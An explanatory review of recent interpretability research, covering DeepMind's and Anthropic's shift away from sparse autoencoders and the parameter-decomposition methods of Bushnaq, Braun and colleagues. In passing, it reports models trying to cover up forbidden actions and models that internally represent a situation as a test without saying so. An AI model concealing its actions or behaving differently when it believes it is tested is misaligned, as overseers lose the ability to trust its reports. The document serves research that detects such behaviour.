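Google DeepMind still releases sparse autoencoders but no longer treats them as its main research problem. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from reverse-engineering whole models, saying that progress had been disappointing. Its researchers would now pick concrete safety problems and try the simplest methods first. The same month, the team released autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, while *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* noted that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". The release also includes transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input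 instead of rebuilding the same activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as a response to a surge of outside work with sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, such as models trying to cover up forbidden actions.

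Some of the team's newer tools don't use a dictionary of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) still rebuilt activations, but from ordinary sentences instead of latents. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The Jacobian lens uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it in October, in *Circuits Updates*.

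A more basic challenge comes from Goodfire, where Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq now work. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. In Anthropic's one-layer model of 2023, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were built to solve a problem that modern networks mostly do not have. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single job.

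## Why did some of the same researchers turn from activations to parameters, and what have they shown?

Cammarata's answer to the faults of sparse autoencoders is to go back to neurons. Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq had already switched at Apollo from splitting up a network's activations to splitting up its weights, after trying to repair the sparse autoencoder by changing its training goal.

### From activations to outputs

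An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations accurately, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. Suppose an activation vector varies a lot along a direction that no later layer reads, and a little along another that decides the next word. The squared error then favours latents for the useless direction. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, warned that such dictionaries may reflect the dataset more than the network's computation. They put the rebuilt activations back into the model, let it run to the end, and trained the autoencoder to keep the model's predictions the same. If p is the original model's list of probabilities for the next token and q is the list after the swap, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

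KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

plus the usual pressure towards few active latents. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. If the original model is evenly split between two words and the altered model gives them 90 and 10 per cent, it is about 0.51.

These end-to-end autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary ones. They also needed fewer latents in total and fewer active at once, and the latents were no harder to interpret. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) described another Apollo method, for finding directions that affect the output and interact with few directions in the next layer. It worked on toy models but not on language models.

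Both methods described activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) objected that a network's mechanisms produce its activations, so a dictionary of activations does not show the mechanisms. A researcher still has to work out how the latents in one layer produce those in the next, and there may be very many connections between them.

Feature splitting makes this worse. If a layer only rotates its input, a transcoder can describe the rotation with more and more latents, each for a narrower kind of input, so the description grows even though the layer is no more complex. Adding parts in this way has no advantage if they must add up to the layer's actual weights.

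The change also allows a new definition of a feature, as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism in the network. Under this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination, whereas it would always count if any function of the input could be a feature.

### Parts that add up to the weights

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of equally long lists, called components. A network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Ideally, one component would hold all those weights, and removing it would not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

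Training has three goals:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
- Only a few should be needed for any one input. The method estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, runs the network again with only the k highest-scoring components, and trains these to reproduce the original output.
- Each component should be simple. A penalty on singular values pushes its matrices towards low rank, meaning that they are sums of only a few terms of the form σuvᵀ.

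Millidge and Black had split GPT-2's weights into terms of this form in 2022. The earlier example, with three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another, shows a limitation of their approach. Let W be a matrix with these directions as its three columns. When only the first feature is present, the network uses only the first column. The natural parts are therefore three matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. But W has only two rows, so a singular value decomposition gives at most two parts. Braun and colleagues raise the same objection to singular value decomposition and add that it handles one layer at a time, whereas a mechanism may span several.

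They tested their method on three toy models. The first had two versions, one storing five features in two dimensions and the other storing 40 in ten. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of the weight matrix, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were roughly 6 to 11 per cent too short.

The second model had 50 neurons and had learned to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs. The method found a component for each input. When the team switched off half the components, the output barely changed as long as those for the active inputs stayed on, but otherwise the error rose sharply. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, and this happened more often in the third model, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

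The method needed far too many computing resources for real models, since every component can be as large as the whole network. It was also very sensitive to its settings, especially k, and nobody knows in advance how many components a real network should need for an input.

### Random masks

The second method, stochastic parameter decomposition, followed in June 2025. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the huge components with subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a single product uvᵀ inside one weight matrix, and it reads its input along v and writes its output along u. A 768-by-768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers, but a subcomponent of it needs only 1,536. Unlike singular vectors, subcomponents need not be at right angles, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns.

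The method also does without gradients as a measure of importance and without a fixed k. Small helper networks predict a causal importance g for each subcomponent on each input. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number, called a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1.

| Causal importance g | Possible masks m | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
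| 0 | 0 to 1 | The network can do without the subcomponent, wholly or partly |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | The network can lose up to 70 per cent of it |
| 1 | exactly 1 | The network needs all of it |

The masked network must give nearly the same output as the original. The helper networks could meet this requirement by setting every g to 1, so a penalty pushes the values down. A subcomponent should keep a high g only where weakening it would change the output.

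On the toy models of superposition, the new method recovered the directions to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1 per cent. It also passed a small test for feature splitting that the first method had failed. For this test, the team inserted a middle layer that outputs its two input numbers unchanged. With 20 subcomponents available, the method used five for the five features and only two for the middle layer.

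The two methods gave different results on the 100-input model. The first split the output weights into about 100 components, one per input, while the stochastic method found a single large component that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues now think the first result was wrong because k was badly chosen. They had not known beforehand which result to expect, so this part of the toy model was not a test with a known solution. The stochastic method also produced roughly 100 components when the penalty on g was too strong, and its results on the multi-layer models varied with the random starting point.

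### Masks chosen to do damage

Random masks can miss combinations of ablations (switching off or weakening parts of a network) that would greatly change the output. Suppose part A raises a word's score by 1 and part B lowers it by 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together would wrongly suggest that neither matters. With a single pair, random masks would often reveal that they do, because they usually weaken A and B by different amounts. But with 100 such pairs, these differences largely cancel and the score typically moves by about 4, whereas keeping every A and removing every B would move it by 100.

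The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition, looks for such cases. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, kept the random masks but added a second optimiser that adjusts the masks, within the limits set by g, to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then has to improve the subcomponents and the predictions of g until these masks no longer spoil the output. In decompositions trained without this step, the team found masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

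An extreme case shows why the test is so strict. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every text in the training data, each giving the right output for its own text, and add one last part to make the total equal the original weights. For any one text, switching off all the other parts would still give the right output, but the parts would be a lookup table and wouldn't show how the network works. The problem becomes visible only when some of the other parts stay switched on.

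A test can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, many unused parts each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An unrestricted optimiser could keep the noise that pushes one way and remove the rest, making a good decomposition fail the test. During evaluation, the team therefore makes the optimiser use one set of random numbers r for a whole batch of texts, so it cannot tailor them to a single text.

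The 2026 method also discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. A subcomponent needed 100 times in a batch now incurs a slightly larger penalty than two needed 50 times each.

### The test on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were still in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

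To see how much of the model this captured, the team measured its loss at predicting the next token, where lower is better. They also worked out how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
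| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Although the losses look close, the last column shows that under ablation the model predicts text only as well as the original did after 8 to 27 per cent of its training. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder was about a tenth, but that autoencoder replaced only one layer, whereas this decomposition covers every layer. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much. The team could easily have improved the last two rows by training on those conditions directly, but the subcomponents might then have given the right output without reflecting the original computation.

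The adversarial results are worse. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimising the masks, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents severely damages the model. The team does not want complete robustness, for the reason above, and argues that a decomposition only has to withstand ablations that people would perform in practice. But it expects that much more robustness is possible, and it cannot yet say how much is enough.

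The evidence on feature splitting is better. The team trained four decompositions, the largest with eight times as many subcomponents available as the smallest. By a stricter count, all four used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, and their accuracy was similar. But when the team enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion.

A second comparison is less convincing than it looks. In a small transcoder, 57 per cent of latents had more than one close match in a larger one, against 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the equivalent test. But subcomponents from different runs often do not match at all. When the team repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the average best cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the vectors u and v, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. In its 2022 report, Conjecture had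 treated agreement between dictionaries as a sign of success. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, it is harder to claim that the method has found the network's own mechanisms.

### Against transcoders

The new method's early lead over transcoders in accuracy depended on how the transcoders were trained. When the team replaced the feed-forward parts of all four layers, subcomponents at first raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. Those transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations, while the subcomponents had been trained to preserve the final output. Once the team trained the transcoders on the output too, the clear lead disappeared. In one comparison, the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 to 0.23, and subcomponents raised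 it by about 0.42.

Those transcoders did well only on the kind of activations they were trained on. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations already altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. Others were trained on altered activations and did badly on the original ones, apparently because they had learned to correct one another's errors. Subcomponents raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 in all of these tests. This is a real advantage for parameter decomposition. It is also a reason for caution about end-to-end training, which the team itself proposed in 2024, because a replacement network can preserve the output without copying the computation.

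To test how easy subcomponents were to interpret, the team gave a language model several texts that activated the same subcomponent or latent, along with one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the team ignored values of g below 0.1, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the output.

### Attention, brackets and a hand edit

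The method's main addition to the earlier work is its analysis of attention. Millidge and Black's decomposition had worked poorly on the query and key matrices, which determine the tokens a head attends to. In the second layer of the new model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens. Both are spread over several of the layer's six heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others made little difference.

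The team also traced how the model closes a bracket. After "< u , v" the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents from the later layers lowers this to 0.046, and the model still predicts a closing mark but favors the wrong kind, such as ")".

A diagram of just 14 subcomponents seemed to explain the prediction, and it worked when the team switched everything else off, but it failed completely under adversarial masks. The diagram that worked under those masks was far more complicated, which suggests that simpler tests can make a network's workings look much less complicated than they are.

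Finally, the team edited the model by hand, choosing a subcomponent that activates on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replacing its output vector u with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The team also trained LoRA adapters, small additions to the weights that developers commonly use to adjust a model. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit. One trained on ten did better on the text around the emoticons but worse on the rest of the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. For now, hand editing might be useful where training examples are scarce or where people need to understand the change.

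### How far the method has to go

Even the successful diagrams show only how strongly one subcomponent influences another, and nobody can calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. The hardest part, explaining how subcomponents combine when they pass through a layer's nonlinear functions, is mostly still to be done. The team also has no general measure of simplicity. A rank-one matrix is easy to write down but may play a complicated role in the computation.

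These results come from the developers' own tests. Separately, Christensen (2025) applied the stochastic method to one layer of GPT-2 Small and used it on a toy transformer to find induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, no one applying the stochastic method had measured how well its results held up under adversarial ablations.

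Whether the approach matters for safety may depend on how much compute it needs. The model in the 2026 test is about a fifth the size of GPT-2 Medium, which Millidge and Black had analysed in 2022 without any training. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. The developers expect larger models to need a larger network and better ways of finding harmful masks. To reduce the compute needed, they suggest decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text, which would miss some of its mechanisms but might be enough to investigate a specific behaviour.
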